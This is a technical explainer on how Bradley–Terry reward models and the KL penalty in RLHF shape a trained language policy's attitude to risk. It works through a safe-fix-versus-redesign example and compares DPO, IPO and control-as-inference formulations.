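# Risk attitudes of KL-regularized policies trained on Bradley–Terry reward scores

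## Comparison scores, the KL penalty and what a risk attitude is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing a rater two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, on these preferences to give any response a single numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

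Reward scores rank responses, but when the quality of a response is uncertain, the distances between scores matter too. Suppose a policy can either give a reliably decent answer or attempt one that will turn out excellent or poor. Even if everyone agrees that excellent beats decent and decent beats poor, the choice depends on how far apart the three scores are. A rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't say how much better it is, or what risk would be worth taking to get it. The spacing comes from the statistical model behind the scores, and the KL penalty also affects how that spacing shapes the policy's behaviour. Together, the model and the penalty give the trained policy an attitude to risk, even if no one intended it.

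### From comparisons to scores

The statistical model is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952 and it took their name. Each item i has a positive strength s_i, and its chance of beating item j is its share of the two strengths:

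P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Dividing the probability of a win by the probability of a loss gives the odds, which are simply s_i / s_j, here 3 to 1. The score is the logarithm of the strength, r = log s, so that a difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

log [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = r_i − r_j

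Solving for the probability gives P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of winning.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this condition, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1955, is enough to derive the model once each item has a single number for its strength. Real raters may not follow this rule, and when they don't, the fitted scores can only approximate their choices.

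The logistic function is also only one way to convert a score difference into a probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) writes the general form as P(y beats y′) = F(r(y) − r(y′)), where the link function F is any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t). (The last condition makes the two responses' chances of winning add up to one.) If each response has a latent value to which random noise is added at every comparison, the distribution of the noise determines F. Gumbel noise gives the logistic link, and normal noise gives the probit link, which in practice usually fits about as well. The link matters a good deal for questions of risk, because comparisons can at best show how often one response beats another, and the link determines how large a score difference that win rate implies. The logistic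 link turns a 90% win rate into a lead of 2.2, and a different link could give a different number.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood. Each data point is a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the rater chose and a response y⁻ that the rater rejected. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the sum over all pairs of

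−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair contributes 0.69 to this sum if the two scores are equal, 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 if it trails by 3, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model gets wrong. When raters disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite lead. Suppose they compare the same two responses many times and the better one wins a share q of the comparisons. If its score leads by d, the average loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). The derivative is σ(d) − q, so the minimum is at σ(d) = q. For q = 80%, the best lead is log 4, about 1.39. With enough data on a pair and freedom to set its scores, the fit recovers the log-odds. An actual reward model sees most pairs once or never and has to generalize, so its score differences are estimates of log-odds that vary in quality.

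Only differences enter the loss, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal policy. The zero point is therefore free. It is convenient to pick one fixed response to each prompt, the comparison response, and to give it a score of 0. A response's win probability p is then the probability that a rater prefers it to the comparison response, and

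r = log( p / (1 − p) ), or equivalently exp(r) = p / (1 − p)

Doubling all the scores would change predicted odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, which the data would contradict. Given the link function, comparisons therefore determine the scale's unit but not its origin.

### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces response y, and let π_ref(y) be the same probability under the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximize

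E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the same responses of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and becomes large when the policy puts probability on responses that the reference policy would hardly ever give. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse to a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a term.

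Notation for the penalty coefficient varies between papers, which can cause mistakes. In Halpern and colleagues' survey, β is the inverse of the coefficient above, so a large β means strong optimization. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses τ for the coefficient above. Below, β always multiplies the penalty, so a small β means strong optimization.

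The optimum has a closed form, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over π, so the objective equals

E_π[ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = −β · E_π[ log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to add up to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

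Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It keeps every response that the reference policy could give and multiplies its probability by exp(r/β), up to normalization. This exponential reweighting is commonly called tilting.

With Bradley–Terry scores the factor has a plain meaning. Because exp(r) is the odds of beating the comparison response, exp(r/β) is those odds raised to the power 1/β:

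π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their win probabilities are 50% and 75%, so their odds are 1 and 3. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives the better response three times as often as the other. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that under strong optimization a small gap in score can move a large amount of probability, and that small errors in the scores are amplified too.

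Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change π*, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which dividing by Z cancels. The policy depends on the scores and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

The policy π* is the best of all possible distributions over responses, but training adjusts the weights of a particular network for a limited time and only approximates it. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is based on the same optimal policy, but it skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. Its derivation takes the formula for π* and solves it for r, so conclusions about the tilted policy also apply to this method, to the extent that its training reaches the optimum.

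### Gambles, certainty equivalents and units

A gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes of different quality. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure outcome whose utility equals that average, so someone who ranks gambles this way is indifferent between the two.

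A gamble with an even chance of paying 0 or 100 euros shows how risk attitude depends on utility. If a person's utility is proportional to money, the certainty equivalent is 50 euros, the gamble's average payout, and the person is risk-neutral. If utility is the square root of money, the gamble's average utility is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, which is the utility of 25 euros. This person is risk-averse and would take 30 euros for certain over a gamble that pays 50 on average. If utility is the square of money, the certainty equivalent rises to about 71 euros, and the person is risk-seeking. The curvature of the utility function determines the attitude. A concave function flattens as it rises, so a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it, which makes the person risk-averse. A convex function steepens, which makes the person risk-seeking, and a straight line makes them risk-neutral. A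 function can also be concave over one range and convex over another, in which case the same person avoids some gambles and seeks out others.

A risk attitude depends on the unit in which outcomes are measured. The person with square-root utility is averse to risk in euros, but we could also record each outcome as the square root of its euro value. In that unit the outcomes are 0 and 10, the certainty equivalent is 5, and the same preferences count as risk-neutral. For money, the choice of unit seems too natural to mention. The quality of a chatbot's answer has no default unit, so calling a policy risk-averse or risk-seeking is meaningless unless we specify one.

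We can measure a risk attitude in scores or in win probabilities. The first term of the KL-regularized objective is an average of scores, so without the penalty the objective is risk-neutral in log-odds. Win probability is arguably the more natural unit, because the chance that a gamble's result beats the comparison response is the average of the win probabilities of its outcomes. Anyone who cares only about winning that one comparison is therefore risk-neutral in win probability.

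A policy that is risk-neutral in win probability is not necessarily risk-neutral in score, or vice versa. Raising the win probability from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. Raising it from 80% to 90% takes the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, which is 1.5 squared. Both steps are ten percentage points, but the second is exactly twice as large on the score scale because score differences are log-odds.

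The comparisons also don't require developers to optimize log-odds. Calandriello and colleagues describe an alternative, identity preference optimization, which keeps the KL penalty but replaces the score with the probability of beating a response drawn from some fixed policy. Its optimum has the same form as π*, with that probability replacing r in the exponent. If the fixed policy always gives the comparison response, then at a coefficient of 0.5 the two responses from the earlier example, at 50% and 75%, end up at a ratio of about 1.65 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The two methods' coefficients are not on a common scale, so these ratios don't show that either method is gentler. But no choice of coefficients makes the methods agree on all responses, because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

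It makes sense to state certainty equivalents as win probabilities, which are easier to picture than log-odds, even when the objective averages on another scale. If an objective averages scores, a gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed win probability whose score equals the gamble's average score.

### A safe answer and a gamble

Suppose a user asks a model to speed up a slow program. The safe option is a well-known small fix that reliably helps a little and has a win probability of 85% against the comparison response. The alternative is to redesign the program's core, which has an equal chance of yielding a win probability of 99% or 30% against the same comparison response.

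These figures don't show where the uncertainty comes from. One possible source is disagreement among raters. In that case, the redesign is one fixed piece of text, and the raters split into two equal groups. In one group, 99% prefer the redesign to the comparison response, and in the other only 30% do. The reward model still has to give the redesign a single score.

The uncertainty may instead lie in events outside the policy. For example, the redesign may rely on a software library that might not work on the user's machine, and the policy gets the result only when a tool runs the code. This is an uncontrolled gamble, because the policy can choose whether to try the redesign but can't influence whether it works.

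The uncertainty may also lie in the policy's own later choices. A language model writes its response piece by piece, and an opening sentence that announces a redesign can lead to a brilliant continuation or a botched one. If the reference policy would write each half the time, the opening is a gamble with equal chances under that policy. But the policy controls the outcome of this gamble. Reward training also reweights the continuations, so the chances may no longer be equal in the tilted policy.

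## Which gambles break even on the log-odds scale

The redesign is easiest to evaluate when the policy cannot influence how it turns out and the reward model scores the finished result. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the training objective then values the redesign at the average of its two possible scores. Writing the objective in terms of win probabilities from the start, as *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) does, helps show what this valuation implies for those probabilities.

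### An objective written in win probabilities

Their Ψ-preference optimization objective (ΨPO) starts from P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′. The competing response y′ comes from some fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never falls as the probability rises. The policy should maximize

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Proposition 1 of Azar and colleagues concerns the case where Ψ is the logit, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ). If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this objective has the same optimal policy as standard reward training. The proof is short. Under Bradley–Terry, P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), and the logit undoes the logistic function, so

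E_{y′∼μ}[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) ] = E_{y′∼μ}[ r(y) − r(y′) ] = r(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[ r(y′) ]

The last term is the same for every y, and subtracting a constant from all scores leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so the two objectives have the same optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shares that optimum.

If μ always supplies the comparison response, then P(y ≻ y′) is the win probability p, and Ψ(p) is the score r. The objective averages Ψ(p) over possible outcomes, just as expected utility averages utility. Ψ is therefore a utility function over win probability, and anyone who trains a policy on Bradley–Terry scores in the standard way is using the logit as that function, even if they did not choose it deliberately.

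The comparison data don't determine this choice. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that an evaluation of a model respects both what raters prefer and how often each prompt, response and opponent occurs if and only if it averages a strictly increasing function Ψ of the preference probability. They also show that under Bradley–Terry, any such Ψ leads to the same optimum when there is no KL penalty, because the policy can always give its highest-scoring response, which has the best chance against every opponent. The shape of Ψ matters when there is a trade-off, such as quality against drift from the reference policy, or the chance of an excellent outcome against the risk of a poor one.

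### The curvature of the logit

The slope of the logit is

Ψ′(p) = 1 / ( p(1 − p) )

The slope of the log-odds is 4 at a win probability of 50%, about 11 at 90%, and about 101 at 99%. A small increase in win probability is thus worth roughly 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, from 99 to 999, so it is worth about as much as moving from 50% to 91%.

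Risk attitude depends on how quickly the slope changes. The usual measure, which Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, introduced and Kenneth Arrow developed at about the same time, is −Ψ″/Ψ′. Dividing by the slope makes the measure independent of the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. For the logit,

−Ψ″(p) / Ψ′(p) = (1 − 2p) / ( p(1 − p) )

The coefficient is about +8.9 at p = 0.1, zero at p = 0.5 and about −8.9 at p = 0.9. A positive coefficient means risk aversion, so the logit is risk-averse in win probability below one half and risk-seeking above it.

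For small gambles, the risk premium (the gamble's average minus its certainty equivalent) is approximately half the coefficient times the variance. An even chance of an 85% or 95% win probability has a variance of 0.0025, so the premium is about −1.1 percentage points and the certainty equivalent is about 91.1%. The exact certainty equivalent is 91.2%. A policy with logit utility would therefore choose this gamble over a guaranteed 91%, even though the gamble's average win probability is only 90%. An even chance of 5% or 15% has a certainty equivalent of only 8.8%, below its average of 10%.

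Economists have proposed utility functions with mixed curvature for people as well. According to HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that utility might be concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at the top, which would explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed measuring outcomes as changes from a person's customary income instead, with utility switching from concave to convex at that level. The logit also switches from concave to convex at the comparison response, but it never turns concave again at the top. Above the comparison response, the policy becomes steadily more risk-seeking in win probability as the answer improves.

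Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, describe Pratt's coefficient as a local measure, and a large gamble can span both halves of the curve. For an even chance of two win probabilities there is still an exact rule: the logit values the gamble above its average m if m is above one half, and below its average if m is below one half. To see why, write the outcomes as m + d and m − d. The average of two log-odds corresponds to the geometric mean of the odds, so the squared odds of the certainty equivalent are

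( m² − d² ) / ( (1 − m)² − d² )

The squared odds of m itself are m² / (1 − m)², which is above one exactly when m is above one half. Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of this fraction makes it larger if it was above one and smaller if it was below one.

The rule doesn't extend to uneven chances. A gamble with a 90% chance of a 60% win probability and a 10% chance of a 0.1% win probability has an average win probability of 54%, but its certainty equivalent is only about 42%. The logit falls without limit as the win probability approaches zero, so a small chance of a terrible answer can outweigh a large chance of a slight improvement.

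### The safe fix and the redesign

The safe fix has a win probability of 85%, so its score is log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73. The redesign's two outcomes, at 99% and 30%, have scores of about 4.60 and −0.85. These average 1.87, which is higher than the safe fix's score, so the policy accepts the gamble. The table compares this result with those from averaging win probabilities and averaging odds. Its last column gives the chance of the excellent outcome at which the redesign would break even with the safe fix.

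| What the objective averages | Safe fix | Redesign | Redesign's certainty equivalent | Choice | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.73 | 1.87 | 86.7% | Redesign | 47% |
| Win probability | 0.85 | 0.645 | 64.5% | Safe fix | 80% |
| Odds | 5.67 | 49.7 | 98.0% | Redesign | 5% |

Someone who only wants to beat the comparison response should take the safe fix, which wins 85% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the redesign. A policy that averages log-odds chooses the redesign instead, giving up about 20 percentage points of average win probability for a chance at the 99% outcome. It would still choose the redesign if that chance were slightly below one half.

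The policy accepts the redesign only narrowly, though, and the choice depends heavily on the excellent outcome's win probability. If that were 98% instead of 99%, the redesign's certainty equivalent would drop to 82%, and the policy would choose the safe fix. To make up for that one percentage point, the poor outcome's win probability would have to rise from 30% to about 46%. A rater would hardly notice the difference between an answer that wins 98 times in 100 and one that wins 99 times, but on the log-odds scale it matters as much as those sixteen points.

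Averaging odds is much more risk-seeking than averaging log-odds. An outcome at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, and how bad the poor outcome is barely affects an average that includes such a large number. HET Website presents a theorem by Pratt that one utility function is more risk-averse than another if it is a concave transformation of the other. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging log-odds never gives a higher certainty equivalent than averaging odds. Log-odds and win probability have no such fixed order, because the logit is concave below 50% and convex above it.

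### Changing the comparison response

All these win probabilities are against one comparison response, and the choice of that response is arbitrary under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose we replace it with a stronger response that beats the original nine times out of ten. The new response has a score of log 9, about 2.2, on the old scale, so every option's score against it is lower by 2.2, and its odds of winning are one ninth of what they were. A response that loses to the original nine times out of ten has the opposite effect.

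| Comparison response | Safe fix | Redesign's outcomes | Redesign's average | Redesign's certainty equivalent in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 98.1% | 99.9% or 79.4% | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| Original | 85.0% | 99.0% or 30.0% | 64.5% | 86.7% |
| Stronger | 38.6% | 91.7% or 4.5% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The policy takes the redesign in every row. Changing the comparison response shifts the scores of the safe fix and the redesign by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.14. But the policy's apparent risk attitude changes. With the original comparison response, it looks risk-seeking because it treats a gamble that averages 64.5% as if it were worth 86.7%. With the stronger one, it looks risk-averse because it treats a gamble that averages 48.1% as if it were worth 42.0%.

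By contrast, when a chooser is neutral in win probability, the description stays the same and the choice changes with the comparison response. This chooser refuses the redesign against the weaker and the original response but accepts it against the stronger one, because the safe fix usually loses to a strong opponent, while the redesign wins when it turns out well. The choice switches when the new comparison response beats the original about 84% of the time.

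Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's choices between gambles don't depend on the comparison response, but they can if raters' preferences don't fit the model. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, so the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Suppose they actually prefer A to C 90% of the time. With B as the comparison response, A leads B by log 1.5, or 0.41. With C as the comparison response, A leads B by log 9 − log(7/3), or 1.35. Averaging the logit then gives different utility differences for different comparison responses, which will change some choices between gambles. The model can fail even when preferences aren't cyclic. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo scores, the chess version of Bradley–Terry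 scores, fail to recover the ranking component of some simple games in which the players do have a consistent order.

Even where the model holds, some comparison responses are more useful than others for estimating scores. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model judges every tested model against a single fixed one, the anchor. It tested 22 anchors on 750 prompts and checked each resulting ranking against one based on comparisons between all pairs. With one judge, a mid-ranked anchor gave a rank correlation of 0.96, while o3, the strongest model in the set, gave 0.82. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons didn't help rank the other models. This is mostly a measurement problem, because when win rates are near 0% or 100%, a large difference in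 score produces a tiny difference in win rate, which a limited sample can easily miss.

### The identity mapping

A developer who wants a policy that is neutral in win probability can set Ψ(q) = q. This is the identity mapping, which gives identity preference optimization (IPO) its name. (Other choices are possible: Ψ(q) = log q, the log-sigmoid of the score, is risk-averse throughout.)

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO partly because the logit rewards a small gain in win probability near 100% as much as a much larger gain around 50%, which they say may be undesirable. Their main concern, however, is overfitting. The logit has no upper limit and becomes infinite when every observed comparison favours the same response, so no KL penalty can offset it. IPO instead uses the identity, which never exceeds one for a probability, so the tilted policy can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities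 by a factor of at most exp(1/β). In their simplest example, one of two responses always beats the other, and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. The IPO optimum gives the better response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. IPO also doesn't need preferences to follow Bradley–Terry, because win probabilities exist either way.

The difference in risk attitude is already visible in the training losses for a single pair. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response y over that of y′, relative to the reference policy. For each observed comparison, IPO penalizes the squared distance between the winner's lead and 1/(2β). If a share q of raters prefers y, the loss is

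q · ( h − 1/(2β) )² + (1 − q) · ( −h − 1/(2β) )²

and its minimum is at h = (2q − 1)/(2β). The lead is a straight line in q, so ten more raters in a hundred always add the same amount. The DPO loss for the same pair has its minimum at h = log( q/(1 − q) )/β. At β = 1, going from 99% to 99.9% agreement raises the IPO lead from 0.490 to 0.499, and the DPO lead from 4.6 to 6.9.

Azar and colleagues also constructed a case with four responses. D beats each of the others 75% of the time, while A beats B 99% of the time but loses to C and D 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, their IPO policy picked D and their DPO policy picked A. They attribute this difference to the 99% figure, but the logit alone can't account for it. When all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's predicted wins add up to its observed wins, so it ranks responses by average win probability. That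 average is 69% for D and 50% for A, so a fully trained DPO policy would also pick D. The reversal must therefore come partly from the mix of pairs in the training data or from incomplete training.

The case shows how sensitive the logit is if the objective averages it directly. Over all four opponents, including a tie with itself, D has an average logit of 0.82 and A has 0.60. Raising A's win probability against B from 99% to 99.9% would raise A's average logit to 1.18 and put it first, but its average win probability would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

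IPO's training loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in comparisons. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the data almost never supply enough of these constraints, so many policies minimize the loss equally well, and some of them are far from the reference policy. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. If there are three responses and μ never produces one of them, the loss does not determine how much probability that response should get. Their uniqueness proof assumes that μ covers every response the reference policy could give, which is hard to arrange for a language model.

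The more basic problem is that μ no longer drops out of the objective. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for any fixed μ there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank a response first even though it beats every other response. For example, suppose μ is uniform, X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 99% of the time. IPO favours Y because its average win probability is about 66%, while X's is about 51%. A Bradley–Terry fit to equally common pairs also ranks Y first, so switching back to standard reward training wouldn't help here. Chen and colleagues show that a μ chosen to suit the particular preferences can always put such a winner first, but this requires knowing a good deal about the preferences beforehand.

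The same paper proves that when Bradley–Terry does hold, IPO ranks responses correctly for every μ. But μ still affects the distances between responses, and those distances determine which gambles the policy takes. In the programming example, the excellent redesign leads the safe fix by 14 percentage points against the original comparison response and by 53 points against the stronger one. More generally, Chen and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, drawing opponents more often from the top of the ranking widens the gaps that IPO learns.

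This matters because developers often train in rounds and collect new comparisons from the current model's own responses. As the model improves, each response is compared against stronger ones. An IPO policy might therefore refuse the redesign in an early round and accept it in a later one, even though no rater has changed their mind about any pair of responses.

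## How the tilted policy treats gambles it controls and gambles it does not

Averaging scores gives the right value for the redesign only if the policy can't influence how the redesign turns out. When the outcome depends on what the policy writes next, reward training changes those later choices too, so an opening that is risky under the reference policy may be quite safe under the tilted one.

### What an opening is worth

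Split a response into an opening a and a continuation c. The tilted policy multiplies the reference probability of every complete response by exp(r/β), up to normalization. The probability that a response starts with a is the sum of these products over all continuations:

π*(a) ∝ Σ_c π_ref(a) · π_ref(c | a) · exp( r(a, c)/β ) = π_ref(a) · E_ref[ exp(r/β) | a ]

The average on the right runs over the continuations that the reference policy would write after a. An opening whose continuations all had the same score v would get the factor exp(v/β). Setting this equal to the average and solving for v gives the opening's certainty equivalent on the score scale:

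V(a) = β · log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | a ]

V(a) is also the highest value of the KL-regularized objective that any policy for continuing from a can achieve. The objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and for continuations of a, Z is the average above and β log Z is V(a). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same identity to compare how far trained policies are from the optimum. Because β log Z is the same for every policy, a policy with a higher average score minus penalty is closer to the optimum.

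In the programming example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to open with the small fix or by announcing a redesign. After announcing a redesign, it writes the excellent version half the time and botches it half the time. At β = 1, exp(r/β) equals the win odds, so the redesign's weight is the average of 99 and 0.43, which is 49.7. The safe fix has a weight of 5.67. The tilted policy therefore chooses the risky opening by 8.8 to 1, or about 90% of the time. The risky opening has a value of log 49.7, or 3.91, the same as a guaranteed response with a 98.0% win probability. Averaging the scores gave 1.87, or 86.7%.

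The premium of 2.03 comes from what the tilted policy does after the opening. It weights the two versions of the redesign by 99 to 0.43 and so writes the excellent one 99.6% of the time. This raises the average score after the opening from 1.87 to 4.57, a gain of 2.70. Moving the chances from 50% to 99.6% incurs a KL penalty of 0.67, which leaves 2.03. The tilted policy botches the redesign only about once in 230 attempts, so it would be misleading to call this a taste for risk. If the reference policy wrote the excellent version only 5% of the time, the two openings would be about equally attractive, but the tilted policy would still follow the risky one with an excellent redesign roughly 92% of the time.

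When the scores don't vary much relative to β, a simpler formula is available. Expanding the exponential and then the logarithm to second order in 1/β gives

V(a) ≈ mean + variance / (2β)

where the mean and variance are those of the score under the reference policy. Spread earns a premium, and a smaller β makes the premium larger. In Pratt's terms, the policy values the opening as if it had the utility function exp(r/β), whose coefficient of risk aversion in score is −1/β everywhere.

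The redesign's two scores lie 2.72 above and below their mean, so the variance is about 7.4. At β = 5, the approximation gives 2.61 and the exact value is 2.58. At β = 1, it gives 5.58 instead of 3.91, which is impossible because even the excellent version scores only 4.60. The approximation also uses only the mean and variance, so it can't distinguish a rare success from a rare failure. For example, one opening might have a 10% chance of scoring 3 and otherwise score −1/3, while another has a 10% chance of scoring −3 and otherwise scores 1/3. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so at β = 1 the approximation values both at 0.5. The exact values are 0.98 for the opening with the rare success and 0.23 for the one with the rare failure.

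### How far the control reaches

The value formula needs only one average over complete continuations because the policy's own choices are the only source of chance in text generation. Adding a token (a word or part of a word) to a text produces exactly one longer text. *Q♯* (2025) builds on this property. In general, the value of a partial answer depends on the values of the possible next states, which depend on the values of the states after those. When transitions are deterministic, this recursion reduces to a single average under the reference policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that developers can therefore estimate the optimal value by sampling answers from the reference policy. When β is small, the estimate depends mostly on the best few samples.

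Some methods leave the exponential out. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method that keeps the reference model's weights unchanged and steers it by combining its next-token probabilities with a value function. This function is the plain average score the reference policy would achieve from that point on. It gives the redesign opening a value of 1.87, so at a steering strength equivalent to β = 1, the method would choose that opening about 53% of the time. But if it steers the next step the same way, it will then pick the excellent version 99.6% of the time. The method undervalues the opening because its value function averages over unsteered continuations.

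Predictions of a real network's behavior based on the tilted policy can err in the other direction. The work on advantage regression mainly considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts. At β = 0.1, a correct answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of a wrong one, so the tilted policy solves the problem more than 99% of the time. No training method guarantees this on new problems, because the network would have to pick out the correct derivation while writing it. Where it can't, the outcome is effectively an uncontrolled gamble, even though the network writes every token. The premium for a risky opening is justified only to the extent that the trained network can control what follows.

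### When chance decides

Now suppose the redesign is an uncontrolled gamble, because it relies on a software library that works on only half of all machines. The library's chances are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they add nothing to the KL penalty, and the objective becomes

Σ_a π(a) · ( E[r | a] − β log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) )

This is the usual objective with the average score E[r | a] in place of a single score, so its optimum is

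π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( E[r | a] / β )

At β = 1, the policy now favours the redesign over the safe fix by only exp(1.87 − 1.73), or 1.15 to 1. It is neutral towards this risk in terms of score, and any risk-seeking in win probability comes from the logit.

The two formulas differ only in whether they average before or after exponentiating, but this can reverse a choice. If the failed redesign had a win probability of 5% instead of 30%, the average odds would barely change, and a policy that controlled the outcome would still favour the redesign by 8.7 to 1. If chance decided the outcome, the redesign's average score would fall to 0.83, and the policy would favour the safe fix by about 2.5 to 1.

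### Conditioning on success

A training method that uses the formula for controlled gambles where chance decides will take risks that the KL-regularized objective doesn't justify. This error arises naturally in control as inference, an approach that treats choosing an action as a problem of probability: assume that things went well, and infer which actions were probably taken. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary variable to each step that equals 1 with probability exp(r). The policy is the probability of each action given that all these variables equal 1. (Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the scores must not be positive, but subtracting the highest possible score from all of them takes care of this.)

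In the example, subtracting 4.60 from every score gives success probabilities of 100% for the working redesign, 5.7% for the safe fix and 0.4% for the failed redesign. A redesign on a random machine then succeeds 50.2% of the time, 8.8 times as often as the safe fix. If the reference policy chooses both equally often, then by Bayes' rule there is a 90% probability that a success came from a redesign.

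For pure text, this calculation gives exactly the tilted policy. With the library, it is wrong because conditioning on success also changes the probability that the library works. The library worked in 99.6% of successful redesigns, but it still has only a 50% chance of working on the next user's machine.

Levine traces the problem to the recursion that computes the values. When the next state is random, conditioning scores an action by the logarithm of the average exponential of the next state's value. One very good possibility can dominate this average even if terrible outcomes are also likely, so the resulting agent takes extreme risks. He explains that the calculation unrealistically assumes the agent can alter the environment's probabilities as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. An agent that could do this would sensibly remove the rare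 disasters that make a risky action unattractive.

His repair is to hold the environment's chances at their true values and optimize only the policy. With a reference policy and a coefficient β, the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = β · log E_ref[ exp( Q(s, a)/β ) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the random next state, Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. Random next states are combined with a plain average, and only the policy's own choices go through the exponential. Levine shows that this is a form of variational inference, which approximates a target distribution with the closest member of a restricted family. The target here is the distribution conditioned on success, and the family contains only distributions the agent can produce by changing its policy.

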